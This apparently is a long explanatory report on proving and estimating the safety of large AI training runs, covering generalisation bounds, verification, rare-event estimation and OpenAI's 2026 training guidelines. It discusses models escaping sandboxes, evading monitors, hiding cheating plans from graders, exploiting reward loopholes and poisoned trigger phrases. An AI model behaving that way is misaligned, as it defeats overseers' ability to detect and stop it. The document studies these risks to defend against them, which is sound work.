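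Confidence in gradual warnings should grow if developers record before each run which failures they expect and how often, and those forecasts keep proving right in both testing and real use. It should also grow if serious failures keep appearing first in mild, clumsy forms. A serious covert failure with no milder precedent would support Yudkowsky and Soares, especially if old records showed that earlier models had recognised the same opportunity and not taken it. A failure that developers had trained away in weaker models but that returned in a stronger one would also support them. Months without an incident are much weaker evidence, because they would be expected both from a well-meaning model and from one waiting for a better opportunity.

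## What can be proved about a network that nobody fully understands?

A proof could put a limit on how bad the next run could be, which the good record of earlier models does not do. Mathematicians can prove some things about a network without knowing how it works. Their best-developed results are generalisation bounds, which set a maximum for how much worse a model does on new examples than on its training examples.

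### Error and file size

Suppose a developer picks a model before seeing any data and then measures its error on n independent examples. The measured error may be lower than the true error by luck. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the chance that it is too low by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²), which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

A trained model needs a stronger argument, because training selected it for doing well on those same examples. The argument has to cover every model that training could have selected. If an engineer can compress the finished model into a file of K bits, it is one of at most 2ᴷ possible models. The chance that the measurement is too low by more than t for even one of them is at most 2ᴷ × e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for t gives a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ:

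true error ≤ measured error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

With K at a billion, n at a trillion and δ at 0.05, the added term is about 1.9 percentage points. If the measured error is 40%, the developer can be 95% confident that the true error is at most 41.9%. The added term depends only on the size of the model and the amount of data, so the developer can calculate it before the run, but can measure the error only afterward.

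A billion bits can hold only 250 million parameters at 4 bits each, though, which is a small model. A trillion parameters of the same size would raise the added term to 118 points, making the bound useless because no error rate exceeds 100%. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than random guessing.

### Bounds for real language models

The formula requires independent examples, but the words in a document depend on one another. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues therefore counted each document as one example in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). This left far fewer examples, so they had to train GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, in an extremely compressed form. They proved that the compressed model picks the wrong next token at most 96.41% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. It often wrote ungrammatical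 text. An ordinary GPT-2 small predicted text far better, but its bound was vacuous.

A year later, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count every token as a data point. This let them use models already trained normally, changing them only by rounding each weight to about 2 bits. With 1.2 trillion tokens, they proved an error of at most 47.5% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2-7B and at most 58.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model predicts text better, but by a rough calculation its size adds about 20 points to its bound, compared with about 6 for the smaller model.

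Counting tokens also weakened what the bound guarantees. It covers new draws of the next token in contexts that appear in the text, but not new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues found looser bounds for the versions of LLaMA2 that Meta had trained further for conversation.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, bounded the loss instead of the number of wrong tokens. In their worked example, a model has 20 training tokens and 3 bits of storage for each parameter. Its loss on new tokens is at most about 1.8 above its training loss, which is typically around 2. A model with a training perplexity of about 7, equivalent to choosing among 7 equally likely tokens, would therefore have a perplexity of at most 45 on new tokens, compared with 50,000 for random guessing. They also showed that the gap should narrow as models and data grow together,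 partly because the information stored in a model grows more slowly than its number of parameters. Larger models may therefore be more predictable on average, which offers some reassurance to a company planning a larger run.

Reinforcement learning was harder to handle because the model generates its own outputs at random and the reward depends on them. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) obtained the first useful bounds for a model with billions of parameters, Qwen3.5-4B. They treated the original model as given, so K counted only the bits needed to describe what reinforcement learning changed. They first trained a "teacher" in the ordinary way, then trained a "student" to imitate it using a tiny number of adjustments, and rounded each adjustment to one of five values.

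The student's adjustments were on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's, yet the student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy came within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy and exceeded the original model's accuracy. But the guarantee covers only the student, and a developer worried about the run itself would be worried about the teacher, which explored freely during training.

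### One harmful action in a million

All these bounds concern averages, so, like perplexity, they can miss rare events. If one in a million of a model's actions is catastrophic, those actions add 0.0001 percentage points to its error rate. The added term of 1.9 points in the first example is about 19,000 times as large.

The usual measures of error also count a wrong guess between "big" and "large" as heavily as an attack on a hospital. A developer could instead count only catastrophes, because the formula works for any score with a fixed range. If the model then made no errors at all on the trillion examples, a sharper version of the formula would apply:

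true error ≤ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

This gives a bound of about 0.07 percentage points, or 700 catastrophes per million actions. That is much better, but still 700 times too weak to rule out a rate of one in a million.

Once a checkpoint exists, a developer can avoid the penalty for model size by testing the checkpoint on examples not used in training. K then disappears from the formula, and with 10,000 examples the added term falls to 1.2 points. This is the usual reason for keeping test data separate. Such testing helps little with very rare actions, for which researchers have ways to make estimates but not proofs.

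A separate problem is that conditions can change after training. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) illustrates this with an invented word, "saferous", which means safe while some condition E holds and dangerous otherwise. Suppose E holds throughout training but stops holding when the company releases the model. Every safe response in the training data is also saferous, so nobody can tell from the data which of the two the model has learned.

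A generalisation bound can't distinguish the two models either. If describing the condition E takes 1,000 extra bits, the added term for a billion-bit model rises by about a millionth of a percentage point. The bound is valid for both models because it applies only to new examples drawn in the same way as the old ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists distribution shift and deliberate attack among the things this kind of worst-case theory does not address.

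Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. Their theorem can cover a model that uses tools over several steps if the tools respond predictably or with a fixed kind of randomness. It does not cover live online services or environments that change between training and use. The three-month run in which a model writes and executes code could easily involve both. The model could even cause the change by learning to reach a part of the computer network it had never seen.

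### Checking every possible input

Formal verification means proving, usually with a computer's help, that a system meets a precise requirement for every input in a defined set, not just on average. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) notes that standards for aircraft and car software already use guarantees limited to a defined set of conditions. Such a guarantee holds without exception, but only under those conditions.

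Most earlier work on verifying neural networks proved only local properties, according to *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). A typical proof shows that slightly changing one particular picture cannot change how the network labels it. This is useful against tampering, but it doesn't cover other pictures or show that the label was right.

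Gross and colleagues wanted to prove how accurate a network is over all its inputs. They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network used in language models, with about 8,300 parameters each. Each network took four whole numbers from 0 to 63 as input and was trained to output the largest. A computer can try all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs, and the record of that computation is a proof. Each additional number in the input multiplies the work by at least 64. A language model reading 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs, which is too many to try.

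To find a shorter proof, the researchers used mechanistic interpretability, working out from the networks' parameters what algorithm they had learned. The networks gave each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copied whatever had the most weight. Because of this simple structure, a network that is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers must also be right on related inputs with four. Using this fact shortened the proof by a factor of about four million. Using more of what the researchers had learned about the algorithm shortened it further, but made the guarantee much weaker.

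| Method of proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use more of the learned algorithm, with careful treatment of errors | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder treatment of errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last steps weaken the guarantee substantially because the explanation is only approximately right. Each part of the network also does small things that look like noise, and a proof has to cover the worst possible combination of this noise. In practice the noise mostly cancels out, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why, in which case a short proof can't use the cancellation.

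The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to produce such proofs automatically with a crosscoder, a second network that describes activity in all of a model's layers in terms of a shared set of features. Its method carries the error forward from layer to layer:

error after this layer ≤ M × error before it + new error

M is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If M is 3 in every layer, an error in the first layer could be 59,049 times as large ten layers later. On a model of 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the method gave useful bounds within some individual layers but none for the whole model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes the procedure as not yet practical for large models.

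A proof about a checkpoint also may not apply once training changes the weights. The 2026 study of self-improving systems considers guarantees that cover every parameter setting within a distance r of a starting point. To use invented numbers, if r is 0.5 and no update moves the parameters by more than 0.001, such a proof would hold for at least 500 updates. This would be very useful in a training run if someone could produce such a proof for a large model.

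### Guaranteed safe AI

It may be easier to prove something about the model's surroundings. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its environment, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability that the system breaks the specification.

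The hardware device that limits outgoing traffic is a simple example. The world model describes packets of data, a counter that adds up their sizes and a switch that cuts the connection. The specification is that no more than 2 gigabytes may leave in any 24 hours. The verifier checks a proof that no sequence of packets can break this rule. The AI model appears in the proof only as a source of arbitrary packets, so the proof holds regardless of the model's goals or intelligence.

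Attempting the proof could also expose a mistake. If the counter resets at midnight, 2 gigabytes can leave just before midnight and another 2 just after. An engineer who tested the device only in the afternoon might miss this, but the verifier would reject the proof.

The main objection is that a valid proof can still reach a false conclusion if its world model is wrong. Castle Bravo's designers could have used a world model that treated lithium-7 as nearly inert to give a valid proof that the bomb's yield would be far lower than it was. Similarly, a proof about the computer network that OpenAI meant to build would not have stopped a model from reaching the internet through the one that OpenAI actually built.

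Part of the reply is in the definition of guaranteed safe AI. The world model doesn't have to describe the world completely, but it should include every effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, deliberately overestimate what could happen. For the traffic device, the model can treat any packets as possible. Every safety argument also relies on assumptions about the world, and writing them down as a formal model lets people challenge them through review and experiment.

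The reply is convincing for a switch or a counter, which engineers can describe exactly and then test. It is much weaker for a model that could persuade an employee to carry a hard drive out of the building. Nobody has equations for what employees will do, and assuming that they will do anything a model asks would make almost every plan fail. It is also harder to specify "no serious harm" precisely than "no more than 2 gigabytes".

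Anthropic's 2026 risk reports did not rest on guarantees of this kind, and the attempt to automate compact proofs got no further than single layers of a small model. For now, a developer planning a large run can realistically use the approach on some of the equipment around the model, which any control argument depends on.

### Acting on the most pessimistic plausible theory

A system could use many world models instead of relying on one that may be wrong. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies such a system. Each of its models, called a theory, gives a probability for every observation and for harm from any proposed action. The system assigns each theory a starting probability, or prior, and updates it by Bayes' rule as observations arrive.

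Misleading observations can make the true theory look less likely, but seldom by much. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability assigned to the true theory has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior. If the prior is 10% and δ is 1%, there is at least a 99% chance that this probability never falls below 0.1%. A system that considers every theory with a probability of at least 0.1% therefore has at least a 99% chance of always including the true one. As long as the true theory is included, the highest chance of harm that any of these theories predicts is an upper limit on the real chance.

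For example, suppose the system has three theories about a proposed action.

| Theory | Current probability | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 97.8% | 1 in a million |
| B | 2% | 1 in 1,000 |
| C | 0.2% | 1 in 2 |

Averaging over the theories gives a chance of harm of about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from C. The cautious limit is 1 in 2, because C is still above the cut-off, so the system would block the action. If further observations reduced the probability of C to 0.01%, the limit would drop to 1 in 1,000.

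This could work as a guard during a reinforcement-learning run, placed between the model and its tools. The guard would need only a list of theories about what the model's actions lead to, not a theory of its goals. But the theorem requires the true theory to be on the list, and the right cut-off depends on that theory's prior, which nobody knows because nobody knows which theory is true. The updating must also be exact, whereas a practical guard would probably be another neural network that only approximates it, so we would again have the problem of trusting a network.

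A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one, but each theory has a smaller prior. One common scheme gives a theory that takes 1,000 bits to describe a prior of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. With δ at 1%, the cut-off must then be below about 10⁻³⁰³. Ordinary wrong theories would still drop out eventually. If each observation halved a theory's probability, this would take about a thousand observations.

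Suppose a theory makes the same predictions as the truth about everything observed so far and predicts disaster only when conditions change. No observation so far counts against it, so if it began a million times less probable than the truth, it stays a million times less probable, which is far above such a low cut-off. The system would then block every action under the new conditions, making it safe but useless unless someone had grounds to raise the cut-off.

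### What undecidability rules out

Some results in computer science seem to show that such efforts are hopeless. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues that no procedure can decide, for an arbitrary AI model, whether its outputs meet a given non-trivial requirement. The argument relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which applies to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

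*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the standard version of the proof, which can be put in terms of safety. For any program X, one can write a new program that first runs X and then, if X finishes, does something harmful. The new program is harmless exactly when X never finishes. A test that correctly sorted all programs into harmless and harmful would therefore reveal which programs finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

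The theorem rules out a single test that gives the right answer for all programs, but it still allows proofs about particular ones. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print "0" will never attack a hospital. A verifier can also return "don't know", and a developer can refuse to run any program the verifier does not approve. The developer would then reject some safe programs but would not run any harmful ones.

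The theorem doesn't cover a network that reads a limited amount of text and then gives one answer, because such a network always finishes and has a finite number of possible inputs. Gross and colleagues checked every possible input to theirs. An agent that can keep working and storing notes indefinitely is closer to an arbitrary program, unless its developer limits its steps and memory. Melo and colleagues similarly want developers to build guarantees into a system's architecture, including a guarantee that it always stops after a finite number of steps, instead of trying to establish alignment afterwards for whatever model training produces.

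Restricting a network's design can make a guarantee possible, but the guarantee may still be impractical. One useful guarantee would be a length such that a model trained on examples up to that length is sure to be right on all longer ones. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no procedure can calculate such a length for transformers in general. It gives a method for transformers that store numbers with fixed precision, as real computers do. But the length can grow exponentially with the complexity of the task, and the paper proves that no method can do better. If the length doubled with each unit of complexity, a task of 100 units would need examples about 10³⁰ tokens long.

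## How can the chance of a rare catastrophic action be estimated?

A bound on a model's average error can't rule out a catastrophic action that happens once in a million episodes. A developer can instead try to estimate how often that action happens. The simplest way is to run a checkpoint many times and count how often the action occurs.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a model takes a catastrophic action in a fraction p of episodes. The chance that it gets through n independent test episodes without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

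p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The rule of three is a simplified formula that gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the exact formula to agents trained by reinforcement learning. To show with 90% confidence that an agent fails in at most 5% of episodes, an evaluator needs about 45 episodes with no failures.

Testing works well for common failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that 299 prompts with no harmful response are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence, and AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, contains 520. But the number of tests needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million tests.

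If a developer tests 100,000 episodes and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, so a run of 100 million episodes could contain 3,000 failures. To show that the expected number of failures in that run is at most 0.001, the developer would need 300 billion test episodes without a failure, which is 3,000 times as many episodes as the run.

The rule also requires independent tests, and developers' published results often don't meet this condition. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results that developers reported. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task, which reveal little about other tasks. Anthropic counted results by task, giving the model 30 attempts at each. If a developer reports 0% without the number of trials, readers can't calculate a bound,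 and the developer may have rounded the figure down.

Fewer tests are enough if a catastrophe takes several steps. Suppose an escape takes three steps, and a developer runs 300 clean tests of each, starting from the point where the earlier steps have succeeded. With 95% confidence, the chance of success at each step is at most 1%. Multiplying the three bounds gives an upper bound of one in a million for the whole escape after 900 tests, though confidence that all three bounds hold is only about 86%. The combined bound can fail if the tests start from situations unlike those a real escape would create. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies statistical guarantees for agents that get a limited number of attempts at a multi-step task.

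### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers had already faced the same problem with software whose failure could kill people. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reports that some safety-critical systems had to average less than one failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take 340 years.

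In a NASA study, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the level of reliability that life-critical software needs. They found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures as engineers fix faults, still require excessive testing.

They also objected to the popular remedy of having separate teams write several versions of a program in the hope that the versions fail independently. Suppose each of two versions fails on 1 input in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1 input in 100 million. If the second version instead fails on 1% of the inputs on which the first fails, perhaps because both teams misread the same requirement, both fail on 1 input in a million.

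Experiments cannot settle which is true. To show that the second version fails on no more than 1 in 10,000 of the first version's failures, engineers would need to examine 30,000 of those failures, and collecting them would take 300 million tests. The same number of tests would let them measure the complete system's failure rate directly.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, distinguish meeting a very high reliability requirement from demonstrating that a system meets it, and say that demonstration is more often the obstacle. Flight software may be safe enough to use even if testing alone can't show it, and the same applies to a training run. Failing to demonstrate that the risk is tiny isn't evidence that it is large, but the developer then needs other support for its claim that the run is safe.

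### Extrapolating from near misses

A test without a failure can still show how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. For a specific sentence, this can be calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, even if the model never produces the sentence during testing.

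One method converts each prompt's elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). It then plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, draws a straight line through them, and extends it to rarer prompts. The mathematics of extreme values gives some reason to expect a straight line but doesn't guarantee one.

In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 prompts. According to the line, one prompt in 100 has at least a 1 in 9 million chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 160,000 chance. The natural logarithms of these chances are about −16 and −12. Because the line is straight on this scale, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm by the same factor, here 0.75. The logarithm is therefore −9 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and −6.75 for the worst in 100,000, which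 is a chance of about 1 in 850. The developer can forecast that a large enough set will include a prompt that triggers the behaviour fairly often, even if they have never seen it.

The slope depends on only ten points, so it can vary between test sets. If the factor were 0.65, the forecast for the worst prompt in 100,000 would be about 1 in 160.

Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice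 questions, and their worst-case forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

These results are good for a method that requires so few resources, but more than a quarter of the misuse forecasts were off by more than a factor of ten. The deployments were also at most a thousand times larger than the test sets, because Jones and colleagues had to check the answers. A developer with 100,000 test episodes and a training run of 100 million episodes would be at the upper limit of that range.

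The prompts in the test and the simulated deployment also came from the same source, and a line fitted to the scores of ordinary prompts doesn't describe unusual ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows what can happen when the test set lacks the worst kind of prompt. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a million test prompts will probably include none, while ten billion prompts in use will include about a hundred.

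They also found large errors with real prompts. They took chatbot users' messages that a filter had marked as toxic and measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example with 250 test prompts, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They train it so that its highest scores lie closer to the line, and block any adjustment that would achieve this by making a prompt riskier. In two artificial settings, including a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60. But the training needs examples of the rare prompts, so it helps less with dangers that nobody has imagined.

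### Making the rare output common

Importance sampling estimates the chance of a rare failure by making the failure more common and then correcting for the increase. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some request 1 time in 10,000, and a developer builds an altered version that does so half the time. The developer samples answers from the altered version and weights each harmful one by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the altered version's. These weights average 1/5,000 here. In 500 samples, about 250 answers are harmful, so the estimate is 250 × (1/5,000) ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. The same number of samples from the original model would probably include no harmful answers.

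In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) build the altered version by adding to the model's internal activity a direction associated with harmful answers. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

They also showed that one answer per request is a poor test. Five safety-trained models gave harmful answers to between 0.3% and 16.6% of 313 harmful requests when they answered each request once. After 10,000 tries per request, the models had given at least one harmful answer to between 17.9% and 99.5% of the requests.

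The saving is useful but too small to measure probabilities as low as one in a billion. The altered model also has to fail in the same ways as the original. If the original has a kind of failure that the altered model almost never produces, the estimate will usually miss it. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing severe failures can be dangerous even during testing. For example, an altered model that tries to escape half the time would need a very secure sandbox.

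Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead searched for the inputs that trigger a rare output. They fed random sequences, such as English words or fragments of code, to transformers with one, two or four layers and estimated how often each model would output a particular token. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, measured over about 4.3 billion runs of each model on each type of input. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once in ordinary sampling.

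Searching for triggering inputs gave the best estimates, but it only works if the search succeeds. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate. If the output behaves as though it were random, each code has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance.

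### Estimates from inside the network

The estimate for the hash is a heuristic argument. It assumes that quantities are independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. New information can overturn such an argument, but not a valid proof.

Suppose a model sends a dangerous command only when two internal signals, A and B, are both active. In 10,000 test episodes, A is active 20 times and B 10 times, but never together. The rule of three allows a rate of up to 3 in 10,000. If A and B are independent, the estimate is much lower:

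20/10,000 × 10/10,000 = 2 in a million

A researcher then examines the weights and finds that A partly activates B, so that B is active in 5% of the episodes where A is. The estimate rises to 20/10,000 × 5%, or 1 in 10,000, which is fifty times the earlier estimate. The researcher needs the weights to choose between the two estimates, because the test record is compatible with both. Even at the higher rate, there is a 37% chance of seeing no dangerous command in 10,000 episodes.

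Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can assume that a network's many small errors are unrelated and mostly cancel. This gives a more precise estimate but no guarantee that it is correct.

Wu and Hilton tested a method of this kind too. They recorded the network's internal state just before it chose a token, split each state into two parts that were uncorrelated across the samples, and combined every first part with every second part. With 65,536 recorded states, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than searching for inputs. They acknowledge that a single token is a simple target, whereas the behaviour people worry about may involve making and carrying out a long plan.

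*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated these comparisons on the same networks. For the rarest tokens, searching for inputs that produce the token often found none, so the estimate was zero. Recombining internal states avoided this problem but overestimated the rarest probabilities, because it treats uncorrelated parts of those states as independent, which they may not be.

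Their own method approaches the rare output in stages. At each stage, it keeps the internal states closest to producing the token and generates variations on them. If a tenth of the states pass each stage, eight stages correspond to a probability of one in 100 million. This method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token, and some estimates were far too low.

The best method depends on how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. If the two are about equally bad, the staged method is usually better. If underestimates are much worse, as they are for a catastrophe, the biased method can be better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu only observed this bias in small networks, so a developer can't treat the method's estimate as an upper bound.

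The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since narrowed its aim to beating random sampling, as *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains. Its researchers conjecture that anything one can estimate by sampling a network can be estimated at least as well by reasoning about the network's structure.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) confirms this in the simple case of untrained networks with random weights. Its method calculates, layer by layer, how the weights change the average, spread and more detailed statistics of the possible inputs, without running the network on any input.

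On networks with 256 units per layer, and given the same amount of computing, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, some versions did worse than sampling. The advantage was clearest for rare events. With computing equivalent to 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 to within 30%, while sampling would nearly always have returned zero.

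The chance is much harder to estimate for a trained network, because training creates relationships between the weights that make independence a bad assumption. Wu and colleagues expect that finding these relationships will require a record of the training. A developer can keep such a record for its own model, but nobody has shown how to use one for a large model.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the centre's longer-term plan, which is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably small. This training may lower the estimate by exploiting the estimator's errors, without making the model safer. The plan therefore requires an estimator that remains accurate even for a network chosen to make its estimate wrong. Wu and colleagues list networks chosen by an adversary as an unsolved case.

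### Starting from a partial belief

Developers usually know something about a model from its training or from similar models before they test it. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few people could defend a precise opinion on whether a rate of 1 in 10 million is more likely than 1 in 20 million.

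In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states, instead of a full prior, only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and reports the least reassuring result (*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, 2022).

Suppose a developer planning a run of a hundred million episodes can justify 90% confidence that a model will never take a catastrophic action, but has no view on the failure rate if that is wrong. The least favourable prior assigns the remaining 10% to the failure rate that makes the model most likely to pass the tests and then fail during the run.

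| Clean test episodes | Highest chance of a catastrophe in the run |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 100,000 | 9.9% |
| 100 million | 2.6% |
| 1 billion | 0.37% |

A hundred thousand clean tests barely change the answer. The least favourable rate of catastrophe is then about 1 in 14 million. At that rate, all the tests would be clean more than 99% of the time, but the run would still have about seven catastrophes.

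A prior that puts all the remaining probability on a single failure rate may not match anyone's actual beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) calls such priors degenerate, but explains that the result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the assessor specifies more of the prior. A developer that finds the result too pessimistic can therefore improve it by justifying more beliefs about the failure rate.

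The initial 90% matters more than most of the testing. If it were 99%, every figure in the table would be about ten times smaller. The initial figure has to come from some other argument, such as the model's similarity to earlier ones, and the calculation can't correct it if that argument is bad.

### What defeats these estimates

Each method estimates how often failures occur under some distribution of inputs, but an attacker can choose the inputs. Suppose someone has poisoned a model's training data so that a particular phrase of 20 random letters makes the model attack. The chance of 20 random letters forming that phrase is about 1 in 2 × 10²⁸. Even if the estimate of that chance were perfect, the attacker could still trigger the behaviour at will by planting the phrase on a web page that the model reads during its run. Even without an attacker, Angell and colleagues found that innocent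 rewordings of a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

A model may also misbehave only under conditions that were absent from the tests, for example when it has a real chance to escape or no longer believes it is being tested. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every situation the model could meet some small probability. Suppose real chances to escape make up one input in a million. To show that the model takes no more than 1 in 1,000 of them, the developer must show that it attempts escape on fewer than one input in a billion overall. Ordinary testing would take 3 billion trials without an escape attempt, so a method for estimating such small probabilities would be very valuable. Someone would still have to define a distribution that includes situations nobody has thought of.

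When failures tend to occur together, a test record provides less evidence than the number of episodes suggests. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 clean episodes over ten days, and the main danger is a network fault that exposes every episode on the day it occurs. The developer has tested for that fault only ten times. Ten clean days show with 95% confidence only that the fault occurs on fewer than 26% of days, which would allow about 23 days with the fault in a 90-day run.

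## What do AI developers argue before and during a training run?

On 20 September 2026, a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions let a model in training reach an outside chatbot. Eight days later, the company published guidelines on what a developer should have to document before continuing any reinforcement-learning run with a frontier model (one of the most advanced). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case, but admits that this is still some way off: "We treat safety cases as an aspirational north star we are building towards." It explains that new complexity emerges at each level of capability, making it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

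The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. As The Indian Express notes, they leave out the later use of a model by staff and customers.

### The argument in the guidelines

OpenAI published a list of good practices, grouped under alignment training, containment and monitoring. Each group supports a different claim about the run.

| Safeguard | Claim | Some of the practices |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | The model will not try to cause serious harm | Check training tasks for loopholes, penalise attempts to exploit them, track how often the model recognises a test |
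| Containment | If it tries, it cannot reach anything outside | Strengthen the sandbox and the systems around it, and attack them with checkpoints from frontier runs |
| Monitoring | If it gets out, people will notice and stop it in time | Watch the model live, alert a person on call, keep records that nobody can alter |

A developer that was certain of any one of these claims wouldn't need the other two. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, alignment training supports a trustworthiness argument, while containment and monitoring support a control argument. None of the three depends on the model being too weak to do harm. OpenAI could hardly have relied on an inability argument, because it had said in August that its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattack ability in its own risk framework.

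The checks on training tasks matter because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Suppose 5 tasks in 1,000 have a loophole that lets the model get full marks without doing the work. A run of 100,000 episodes could reward cheating 500 times. OpenAI wants AI agents and people to review the tasks, and wants graders to penalise a model that exploits a loophole.

It also recommends that developers keep automated graders from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning. If a grader marks a model down for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing down its plan. Its behaviour would look better, and the monitors would lose some of their best evidence.

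Using checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the sandbox addresses a weakness in the three-month example, where the estimated chance of evading the monitors came from trials with an older, weaker model. But a strong checkpoint that is trying to escape is dangerous, so OpenAI asks for a safety analysis before such a test.

OpenAI wants its monitoring to have high recall, the share of harmful actions that the system flags. High recall usually brings many false alarms. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of 10 million harmless actions, people would have 10,000 alerts to read. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company deals with this by using detectors that need little computing to inspect the model's internal activity at every token. These detectors pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more and more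 computing. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the monitored models.

Each additional stage can also filter out a real alarm. If the detectors catch 99% of harmful actions and two later stages each pass on 95% of the real alarms they receive, the whole system catches about 89% of harmful actions.

### Dissent, approval and the power to pause

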